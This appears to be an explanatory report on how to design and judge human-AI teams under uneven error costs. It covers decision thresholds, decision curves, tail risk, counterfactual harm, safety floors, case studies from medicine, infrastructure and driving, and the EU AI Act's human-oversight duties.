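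The same costs determine how suspicious a case must look before it is worth flagging. If a case has probability $p$ of being positive, clearing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}=\frac{1}{1+r}.$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Millard and colleagues note that people often use 50% by default, even when one error is much worse than the other. They suggest a low threshold for preventing heart disease with drugs that do little harm, and a higher one when a positive result leads to major surgery.

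Which cases a person should see also depends on how bad each kind of error is, but the earlier rule for passing cases on treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the model is 97% sure that one case is negative and 97% sure that another is positive. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, accepting the "negative" answer has an expected harm of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, while accepting the "positive" one has an expected harm of 0.03. A cut-off based on confidence treats the two cases alike, although a person's time could do far more good on the "negative" one.

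Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated this problem for AI agents that take 20 actions to finish a task. Some actions, such as a search, do little damage if they go wrong, while others, such as a transfer of money, can't be undone. A safeguard could let an action through, verify it, test it in isolation or ask a person to approve it. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which actions to scrutinize most, all using the same amount of computing.

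| Basis for scrutiny | Tasks with no failed action | Tasks with a seriously harmful failure | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 48.8% | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Severity of failure | 43.5% | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Chance × severity | 46.3% | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 47.0% | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

CASEL also multiplies chance by severity, but then weighs the remaining risk against the burden of each kind of check. None of the four is best in every column. Scrutiny based on the chance of failure completes the most tasks and takes the least human time, but it allows the most harm. The simulation assumes that human approval prevents 96% of failures, which seems optimistic given how often people in the experiments described earlier accepted wrong answers.

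### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* works out how bad a missed cancer is, compared with a needless biopsy, from how likely a cancer would have to be before a doctor recommended a biopsy. Many doctors could state that probability, though few could put a number on the harm of a missed cancer directly. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. Nine of those ten biopsies would be needless, so a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would choose a biopsy only if his risk were at least 20% counts a missed cancer as four times as bad.

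The method uses this exchange rate to convert false alarms into the same unit as caught cases. For a threshold $t$ and $n$ cases, the *net benefit* is

$$\text{NB}=\frac{\text{positives caught}}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}.$$

The table gives the net benefit for the invented example, multiplied by its 10,000 cases so that the unit is positives caught per year. It uses the cautious version of Team B and adds the option of flagging every case. Flagging no cases always scores zero.

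| Threshold | False alarms that one caught case is worth | Human alone | Model alone | Team B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 879 | 663 | 913 | 526 |
| 10% | 9 | 856 | 622 | 883 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 729 | 400 | 721 | −2,857 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 | 0 | 430 | −8,000 |

At a threshold of 10%, Team B's lead over the person is worth as much as catching 28 more positives a year with no extra false alarms. At 30%, the person is slightly better. The two are equal at about 27%, which corresponds to the earlier ratio of 2.75.

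Reasonable people could fall on either side of that line. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers when to send a sample for expert review or a tissue test, and treats thresholds from 5% to 30% as the relevant range. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at the 5% threshold, and 2.33 times as bad at 30%. If the invented organisation used the same range, Team B would win at most thresholds but lose at the highest ones.

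Flagging everything is a useful comparison because it requires neither a person nor a model. It beats the model alone once a miss is about 28 times as bad as a false alarm, and the person alone once a miss is 86 times as bad. In the prostate example, biopsying every man with a raised blood test is the best policy for doctors with thresholds below 2 or 3%.

The table keeps each arrangement's decisions fixed. In a full decision curve, the model would flag more cases at lower thresholds, as it should when misses matter more. This works only if its probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine a model that divides every risk by ten. It still ranks patients correctly, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and decline the biopsy.

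*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) lists several reporting guidelines for medical prediction models that recommend or at least mention this kind of analysis. But the average net benefit over all thresholds is usually not a good summary. Millard and colleagues show that net benefits at different thresholds are comparable only under special assumptions, because a false alarm has a different value at each threshold.

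### Why seriousness is different from risk aversion

Net benefit is an average, and Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should generally choose the option with the best average, even if its advantage isn't statistically significant. They give the example of someone hurrying home for an appointment who can take a bus that averages 30 minutes or one that averages 35, with journey times that vary by similar amounts. If the faster bus instead occasionally took two hours, she might sensibly be risk-averse and choose the slower one, accepting a worse average to avoid a very bad outcome.

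In the invented case, suppose the person misses 100 positives every year. Team B usually misses 60, but in one year in a hundred something about the cases changes, nobody notices, and its model misses 500 more. Team B's average then rises only to 65 misses a year, but it misses 560 in the bad year.

With the disaster year included, Team B does less damage on average than the person when a miss is more than 3.14 times as bad as a false alarm, and its advantage grows as misses become more serious. Over a typical century, Team B would miss 6,500 positives and the person 10,000. Someone who rejects Team B because of the disaster year must therefore care about how the misses are spread over the years as well as how many there are.

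A common way to measure this is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst share of outcomes. For the worst 1% of years, Team B's CVaR is 560 misses and the person's is 100. A planner who cares about both ordinary and terrible years could give this figure a weight $q$ and the overall average the remaining weight. Counting only misses, she should reject Team B when

$$65(1-q)+560q>100,$$

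which means when $q$ is above about 7%. False alarms lower the cut-off, because they reduce Team B's advantage in an average year. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is just under 5%.

The result also depends on what share of years counts as the worst. If the planner looks at the worst 5%, only one in five of those years is a disaster and the others have 60 misses each, so Team B's CVaR is 160.

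| Worst share of years | Team B's average misses in those years | The planner rejects Team B if their weight is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 560 | 7% |
| 5% | 160 | 37% |
| 10% | 110 | 78% |
| 20% | 85 | (never) |

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is part of research on training systems to limit this quantity instead of average loss. It cites Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), an early paper on how to do so. These methods can find the best policy only after someone has chosen the share and weight.

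### Whether a planner should be risk-averse

A planner who rejects Team B avoids one terrible year in a century but accepts about 3,500 more misses overall, which is hard to defend to the people affected. Someone with a positive case has a 10% chance that the person will miss it and a 6.5% chance that Team B will. If she didn't know which year it was and considered only her own chances, she would choose Team B.

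The best argument for rejecting it is that 560 misses in one year may do more than 5.6 times the damage of 100. If the misses are cancers, hospitals may be unable to treat so many late cases at once, and the public may stop trusting the programme. But an organisation that expects this can include it in the measure by counting each additional miss in a year as more harmful than the last. It may then need no separate allowance for risk aversion.

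The case for caution is stronger when many organisations depend on the same model. If 100 hospitals used separate models that failed independently, about one would have a disaster in a typical year, and the national total would be fairly steady. Sharing a model reduces its cost, as Li and colleagues calculated, but if all 100 hospitals used the same one, any disaster would affect them all at once.

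A real organisation also wouldn't know that the chance of a disaster was one in a hundred. If the chance were above 8% a year, Team B would miss more positives than the person even on average. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance was below 8%, the organisation would need about 36 years without a disaster. Doubts about Team B may therefore reflect uncertainty about how many positives it misses on average more than aversion to risk.

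*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a cautious rule under which a user hands over a type of task only if a pessimistic estimate of the AI system's error is still acceptable. The rule protects users for whom one bad failure could outweigh many small gains. But it slows their learning, because they get little evidence about the system's error on tasks they never hand over.

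### Building caution into the division of work

In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) made an early attempt to include attitudes to risk in a team's design. They trained a software manager to decide which of two agents should steer through a grid of squares, some of which ended the task in failure. Each agent had its own aversion to going near those squares. The manager had a separate limit and intervened whenever the team came too close. The score was the number of steps plus the number of interventions, so lower was better.

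In one example, a very cautious agent took 18 steps to the goal. A bolder one took 14 and triggered one intervention, for a total of 15. In tests on a maze where 15 was the best possible score, managers averaged about 15.5 when one of the two agents had no aversion to risk, but 17 when both were cautious, because a manager can't get a team to take a shorter route that neither agent will take.

The method allows the manager and the team to have different attitudes to risk, which real organisations need. But the tests used software in place of humans, and every agent always reached the goal, so the results can't show whether such a manager prevents disasters. Distance from a failure is also only a rough substitute for the chance and size of a loss. A companion paper, *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024), applied the approach to simulated driving, where the manager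 could switch between a human and an AI driver after a breach of a safety limit. In some cases the team performed up to 87% better than its best member alone.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a project that an AI agent can run alone or a person can direct with AI help. Each error makes further errors more likely for a while, since the agent may build on a false claim it has already made. The supervisor tries to maximise the value of the project minus its costs and a penalty for instability, and the weight on that penalty represents her aversion to risk. Unlike CVaR, this penalty also applies to sudden improvements.

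In two sets of records from AI agents, Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. They then trained a system to switch control between a person and an AI agent in a simulation. When the AI agent started in charge, the person had control for 0.9% of the time if errors triggered others at half the standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength, and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed part of the cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times the standard level cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. These comparisons varied the danger of errors and the cost of human work, so they don't show how much the supervisor's own attitude to risk would matter.

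Taking back control also gives the invented organisation a better option than accepting or rejecting Team B. The disaster year has 500 extra misses because nobody notices the change. If someone noticed after a month and gave the easy cases back to the person, there would be about 42 extra misses. The 5% sample of easy cases suggested earlier would probably be enough to reveal the change. It would turn up a positive missed by the model about once every two years in normal times, and about twice a month in a disaster year.

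This works for errors that an organisation can survive and learn from. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers errors that no later gain can make up for, such as a fatal mistake by a surgical robot. A system that learns by trial and error can't safely try everything once in that setting, so Plaut's method keeps it from learning on inputs that look too unfamiliar. Some organisations go further and set minimum standards that must be met however good the average result is.

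*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses "risk" to mean expected loss, either in total or per case that the model decides, rather than rare disasters. Neither figure would show that a model's errors might all occur in one year.

### Harming cases the person would have got right

A team with a better average can still do worse on some cases. A case suffers *counterfactual harm* if the person would have got it right without the model but the team gets it wrong. On the figures assumed for the paired trial, Team B harms 170 cases a year and helps 100. Even Team A harms the 50 cases on which the person gives up a right answer.

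A simple count of harms can mislead, just as a simple count of errors can. At the cautious setting, at most 10 of the 170 harmed cases are misses, and the rest are false alarms. At least 40 of the 100 helped cases are positives the person would have missed. Someone who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm will therefore think Team B does more good than harm, even though it harms more cases than it helps.

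Counterfactual harm is also hard to measure, because a case normally gets one decision, made either with or without the system. Recording the person's judgment before she sees the advice, as the seven clinical studies did, gives an approximation. But someone who knows advice is coming may think less carefully about her first answer.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to estimate harm before anyone uses a system. The paper studies systems that require a person to choose from a short list of possible answers. It assumes that someone who can pick the right answer from a long list can also pick it from a shorter one. Harm then occurs only when the system removes the right answer and the person would have chosen it unaided, so researchers can estimate harm from people's unaided answers.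 No experiment can verify this assumption for individual decisions. A weaker version, about average success rates, can be tested, but it often leaves a wide range of possible values for the harm.

Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to blurred photographs with 16 possible labels, using answers from 145 people working alone and 2,751 people working with short lists. Every setting that removed any options caused some counterfactual harm. Requiring this harm to stay below 1% of cases ruled out the most accurate settings, so protecting people from it meant more wrong answers overall. The calculation treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, and weighting them by their consequences could change which setting is best.

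Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, combine a limit on harm with a requirement that the AI system add something. The person first lists the answers she considers possible. The system then removes unlikely answers from her list and adds likely ones that she left out, subject to two conditions:

- When her list contains the right answer, the system may remove it in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases.
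- When her list lacks the right answer, the system must add it in at least a share $1-\delta$ of cases.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists meeting both conditions come from two cut-offs on the probability of each answer, one for answers the person listed and one for answers she did not. They tested this on synthetic patient records with $\varepsilon$ set at 2%.

| Source of the list | Lists containing the right diagnosis | Average length |
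|---|---|---|
| "Human" alone, naming two diagnoses where possible | 87% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5 alone | 93% | 1.95 |
| "Human" and GPT-5 | 93% | 1.65 |

The combined lists were shorter than GPT-5's own and just as reliable. But the "human" lists came from a rule-based diagnostic program, and someone would still have to choose a diagnosis from the final list. The basic guarantee also depends on future cases resembling past ones, although another version of the method adjusts its cut-offs as results come in.

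*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) argues against choosing between options by comparing how many people each harms and helps. In its hypothetical example, doctors can give tuberculosis patients no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics, and the possible outcomes range from death to a full cure. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics help at least as many as they harm compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics harm at least two thirds of patients compared with no treatment. A doctor who always switched to the less harmful option would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

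The circle arises because the count doesn't measure how much better or worse each outcome is. Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a value and comparing the averages, which can't produce a circle. In their example, if the six outcomes have values from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5.

This is a good reason not to use counts of harm to rank a series of new arrangements against one another. It is a weaker objection to a limit on harm, measured against one fixed standard such as the person working alone, because every team then faces the same test and no circle arises. An organisation might want such a limit because it is more responsible for errors its new system introduces than for errors people would have made anyway. People who would have gained from a more accurate system may not find that distinction persuasive.

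### Whose preferences count

Someone has to decide how bad a miss is, how much weight to give terrible years and whether to limit counterfactual harm. The worker, the institution and the people affected may disagree.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a conflict between a worker and her institution. She can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Let $p$ be the chance that the final result is right and $c$ the cost of her effort. Her utility and the institution's are

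$$U_W=b_W\,p-\ell_W(1-p)-c,\qquad U_I=b_I\,p-\ell_I(1-p)-\xi c.$$

The $b$ terms are each party's benefits from success, the $\ell$ terms are their losses from failure, and $\xi$ is the share of her effort that the institution counts as a cost. She chooses what is best for her, and that choice also affects the institution's outcome.

In the paper's illustrative settings, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, failure loses the worker 6 and the institution 12, and $\xi$ is 0.3. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. The table applies these settings to a worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task.

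| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's utility | Institution's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Hands it over without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Hands it over and checks, if she is good at finding errors | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is good at finding errors will hand the task to the AI model and check the result, which benefits both her and the institution. For a worker who is poor at finding errors, checking takes too much effort for the errors it finds, so her best choice is to hand over the task without checking. She then gains 1.1 and the institution loses 1.9, even though she reasoned correctly.

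With these numbers, this worker would prefer to do the task herself if she had as much at stake in the result as the institution. But Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives doesn't always help the institution. Improving the AI system doesn't always help either, because it can lead some workers to stop checking, as in Dell'Acqua's theory.

The model has no separate term for the patient or applicant, whose interests may differ from both the worker's and the institution's. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with young children, who is anxious to find any dangerous cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. If their thresholds for a biopsy are 5% and 20%, a 10% risk should lead to a biopsy for the first patient but not the second. A doctor can ask patients what they prefer, but the AI model in Team B applies the same threshold to all 7,000 of its cases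 unless someone records each patient's preference and gives it to the model.

The people affected often have conflicting interests. Replacing the person with the cautious Team B leads to 40 fewer misses but 110 more false alarms, and the benefits and harms mostly fall on different people. Choosing $r$ settles how the organisation weighs one group against the other, but it doesn't compensate anyone who receives a false alarm.

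Even experts who share aims can disagree about what counts as serious. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), clinicians reviewed the decisions that AI systems made on the way to a diagnosis, and they agreed least about potential harm. An AI judge rated 50.0% of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judge and the clinicians scored 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. An organisation therefore can't avoid the problem by asking a model to set the weights.

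It may not need to settle every disagreement, though. Without the disaster year, the cautious Team B has 110 more false alarms than the person, 40 fewer misses and 700 fewer hours of work. If a false alarm is less bad than about 6.4 extra hours of work, the saved hours alone outweigh the extra false alarms, and Team B is better than the person however serious a miss is. People who disagree about $r$ can then agree on Team B. They can't with the less cautious setting, because whether the saved hours outweigh its 60 additional misses depends on how serious a miss is.

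## Safety requirements: severe failures, minimum standards and mandatory human roles

People who disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may still agree that some results are unacceptable. An organisation can therefore set a *safety floor*, a minimum standard that every arrangement must meet, however many hours it saves and however good its average performance is. Synergy and semi-automation then help to choose among the arrangements that meet it.

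### Applying the floor first

Suppose the invented organisation decides that it must not miss more than 200 positives in any foreseeable year, including the one year in a hundred when the cases change and Team B's model misses 500 more. If $D(a)$ is the number of misses in the worst foreseeable year under arrangement $a$, the organisation has to solve

$$\min_a\; kE(a)+wW(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(a)\le 200.$$

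The table uses Team B's cautious setting and adds a version in which the person also judges a random 5% of the easy cases without seeing the model's answer. We assume that this check reveals the change after a month, and that she then takes back all the easy cases for the rest of the year.

| Arrangement | Misses in an average year | Misses in the worst year | Human hours in a normal year | Passes the floor? |
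|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Model alone | 305 | 800 | 0 | No |
| Team B | 65 | 560 | 300 | No |
| Team B with the 5% check | 61 | 138 | 335 | Yes |

Without the check, Team B misses fewer positives on average than the person does but still fails the minimum standard. Adding the check, which takes 35 hours a year, allows it to pass. But the person would have to work about 940 hours in the bad year, so the organisation can't dismiss her or fill all her free time with work that can't be postponed.

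The choice of floor can determine which options pass. If someone notices the change after a fraction $f$ of the year, the checked team misses $100+460f$ positives. To meet a floor of at most 120 missed positives, the organisation would have to notice within about 16 days. If it couldn't, only the human working alone would pass, but the human would miss about 39 more positives in an average year than the checked team.

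The main objection to a floor is that it makes the 201st miss intolerable when the 200th was ordinary, and that this leads to worse results in the average year. But an organisation can set a floor without knowing how likely a bad year is, as long as it judges that one could happen. A floor is also harder for a manager with a tight budget to bargain away.

### Adequate for what, and for whom

Synergy measures a team only against its own members. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* objects that very unskilled people and very inaccurate models can therefore achieve it by being "less bad together". For example, a team that gets 35% of cases wrong still has synergy if the person alone gets 40% wrong and the model alone gets 45% wrong.

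A team can also make fewer errors overall while making more in one group. Suppose 1,000 of the invented organisation's 10,000 cases come from a minority, and the person alone gets 5% wrong in both the minority and the majority. Team A's 450 errors could consist of 360 in the majority (4%) and 90 in the minority (9%). The team would then meet the synergy criterion while almost doubling the minority's error rate.

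*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* concludes that complementarity is worth having only subject to other constraints, which supports applying minimum standards first. A maximum error rate of 6% in every group would rule out this version of Team A. Checking that a team meets this standard can take more than a year, however. With 1,000 minority cases a year and a true error rate of 5%, one year's results have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, too wide to show that the rate is below 6%.

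### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Some of the worst results come from how people respond to a model's mistakes, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

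Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both. In every condition they also saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data in the notes didn't support the prediction. Rayo thinks the solid red bar that displayed the prediction overwhelmed everything else.

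When the algorithm gave a misleading prediction, nurses got some cases wrong that they found easy on their own. The algorithm struggled with these cases, and synergy depends on this kind of difference, so the nurses and the algorithm would have looked like a promising team before the experiment. Morey and colleagues found that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and they don't attribute the results to a lack of effort.

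An average could easily hide this. Suppose a tool is at its best on nine cases in ten and at its worst on the tenth. At the midpoints of the two ranges, and assuming the percentages have the same baseline, average performance would rise by about 43%, and a hospital that looked only at that figure would buy the tool.

The experiment provides limited evidence about hospitals because nearly all the participants were students and ten cases can include only a few at each extreme. It also measured how much harm a misleading prediction does, but not how often a working system would produce one. A hospital needs both numbers to know whether a team meets the minimum standard.

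Morey and colleagues propose *Joint Activity Testing*, in which people and AI are tested together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly, and each result is reported separately. This is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases. They also warn against relying on patches for the failures a test reveals, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can create new ones. They would rather help people recognise failures and recover from them.

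The same split is revealing for Team A, even though nobody designed that example for the purpose:

| Cases | Human alone | Team A |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 on which the model is right | 200 errors (2.2%) | 100 errors (1.1%) |
| 1,000 on which the model is wrong | 300 errors (30%) | 350 errors (35%) |

The advice halves her errors when the model is right and increases them by a sixth when the model is wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If these include most of the dangerous cases, an organisation could reasonably require the team to do at least as well on dangerous cases as the person alone, and Team A would not meet that requirement.

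Such tests are still unusual. Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research in *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* and found that the most common measures were subjective, such as users' trust and attitudes. These are a poor substitute for measured performance. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the evaluation group METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

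### Power grids, railways and air traffic control

Grid operators try to keep electricity flowing at a reasonable cost without overloading any line, since an overload can set off a chain of failures and a blackout. They can reroute power, change how much generators produce or, as a last resort, limit consumption. The sector has long had a minimum standard, the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component. Operators normally cannot choose a plan that breaks this rule, even if it is cheaper.

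Which human role is suitable depends mostly on how much time there is to act. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four human roles in critical infrastructure. People are too slow to balance loads within milliseconds, so the system acts alone within preset limits. During steady operation, a person supervises and can step in. To restore service after a failure, the system needs a person's approval before it acts. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits.

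Synergy is a sensible aim for planning some hours ahead, when operators have time to compare options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several different plans for avoiding overloads, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out. The paper doesn't report whether the operators' choices are better than the tool's or than those they would make without it.

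Railway controllers reschedule and reroute trains after a delay or breakdown, and good performance largely means restoring the timetable quickly. The minimum standard is that trains must not collide. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) lists the grades of automation used in public transport, from manual driving to unattended trains. Even at the second-lowest grade, where a person drives, the train has automatic protection. If a separate system of this kind prevents collisions whether a person, a model or a team does the rescheduling, the railway can choose among the three by comparing only delays and staff time.

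Air traffic controllers have a measurable minimum standard, the distance they must keep between aircraft. In cruising flight under radar, this is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Their performance is how much traffic they can handle while meeting that standard, which is limited in practice by the number of aircraft they can monitor. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a forecast that traffic will grow by 2% a year, while new controllers take a long time to train. Semi-automation therefore fits well, because controllers can use the attention a tool saves to handle more aircraft. Some of the planning happens up to seven days before a flight, which leaves people ample time to review the software's recommendations.

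### Automated driving

The main measure of a self-driving car's performance is the number of crashes and injuries over a given distance, and some countries' laws base the minimum standard on human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. In 2025 the government said it would bring the full Act into effect from the second half of 2027.

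A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose average drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, careful ones have 60 and an automated car has 75. Replacing average drivers with the car would prevent a quarter of their crashes, but the car would still fail the stricter standard. That standard may be justified if people would reject a technology that made mistakes a careful driver would have avoided. But until a better car arrived, some people would be hurt in crashes that this one would have prevented.

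Once a self-driving system meets the minimum safety standard, its benefit to the person in the car is mostly free time, so semi-automation is the natural criterion for judging it. An emergency braking system saves the driver no work, so it is better judged by whether the driver and the system together crash less than the driver would alone.

### Sorting patients by risk

In medicine, measuring performance means counting both missed illnesses and unnecessary treatment, and the best arrangement can differ between patients. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) draws on a 2023 analysis by Dai and Singh. The analysis recommends using AI as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients, so that a specialist sees only those it flags, and as a second opinion after the specialist for high-risk patients.

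To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the specialist and the AI system each detect 90% of ill patients and wrongly flag 10% of healthy ones, with independent errors. With a gatekeeper, a patient gets treatment only if both flag her, while with a second opinion she gets it if either does.

| Group of 1,000 patients | Arrangement | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Patients the specialist sees |
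|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (10 ill) | Specialist alone | 9 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Low risk (10 ill) | AI as gatekeeper | 8 | 10 | 108 |
| High risk (400 ill) | Specialist alone | 360 | 60 | 1,000 |
| High risk (400 ill) | AI as second opinion | 396 | 114 | 1,000 |

The gatekeeper is a form of semi-automation that saves 89% of the specialist's work but misses about one more patient. The second opinion saves no work and is meant to achieve synergy. A minimum standard would probably limit the share of ill patients that either arrangement may miss. If the standard required detecting 85% of ill patients, the gatekeeper would fail because it detects 81%, and the hospital would have to make the AI system flag more patients.

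Dai and Singh found that it was sometimes best not to use AI at all for patients at intermediate risk, even though their cases are the most uncertain.

For high-risk tasks, Afroogh and colleagues suggest keeping people involved even when AI performs better on average, since people may catch rare but severe errors. The nurse experiment is a reason to test that assumption before relying on it, because the nurses often didn't recognise errors.

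### Whether someone who only monitors can take over in time

Many safety plans rely on a person who does nothing until the system fails. She then has to notice the failure, work out what is happening and act before the harm occurs. This is impossible for power grid tasks that take milliseconds, easy for flight planning a week ahead, and somewhere in between for driving.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, normally gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins to stop on its own. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in that time. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers who faced no emergency took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. Ten seconds is enough for many people but not for everyone, so the car must be able to stop by itself.

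Failures are harder to handle when the system doesn't detect them and so doesn't request human help. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software didn't correctly predict her path. The operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep operators attentive. In autumn 2017, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

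Such lapses are likely because someone watching a system that almost never fails has little to keep her alert. The failures she does have to handle also tend to be the difficult ones. Marot and colleagues recall the old warning about the "ironies of automation", that operators of automated systems need more skill than before, and a lighter workload, to handle the hardest situations. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information worsen people's judgment in a crisis, when a plan may depend on it.

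Designers can give the person more time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own action. This helps only if low confidence is a good predictor of trouble. They also recommend that a fully automated system be able to fall back in stages after a fault, so that a person can take detailed control of part of the work. Where neither method leaves enough time, the minimum safety standard has to depend on something other than the person, such as a simple mechanism that shuts the equipment down.

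### What EU law requires

The law can require a human role whether or not it improves the results. In the EU's AI Act, the relevant duty covers *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, public benefits and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

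- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use any high-risk system to assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it.

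These duties don't apply yet. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, an amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

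The amendment also narrowed the meaning of *safety component*, a term that helps determine whether a system is high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Tools that only assist users or optimise performance don't count. Two similar grid tools could therefore face different duties if one provider sold its tool for preventing blackouts and the other for cutting costs.

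Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act allows fully automated operation as long as people can oversee the system. Team B could probably comply even though its model decides 7,000 cases alone, especially with the 5% check and someone who has the authority to stop the model. The Act also doesn't set a share of errors that the overseer must catch. An organisation could train her, warn her about automation bias and give her a stop button, and its team could still do as badly as the nurses did when the predictions were wrong. Morey and colleagues similarly criticise Article 14 for calling for oversight without addressing how AI changes people's decisions.

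### Why a person may be worth keeping when the model does better

A legal requirement for a person to decide each case rules out using the model alone. With the invented organisation's improved model, which does better alone than the team does, the requirement would add 82 errors and 1,100 hours of human work a year. Neither the synergy criterion nor the semi-automation criterion justifies this. The human role is therefore worth having only if it provides a benefit not measured in errors or hours.

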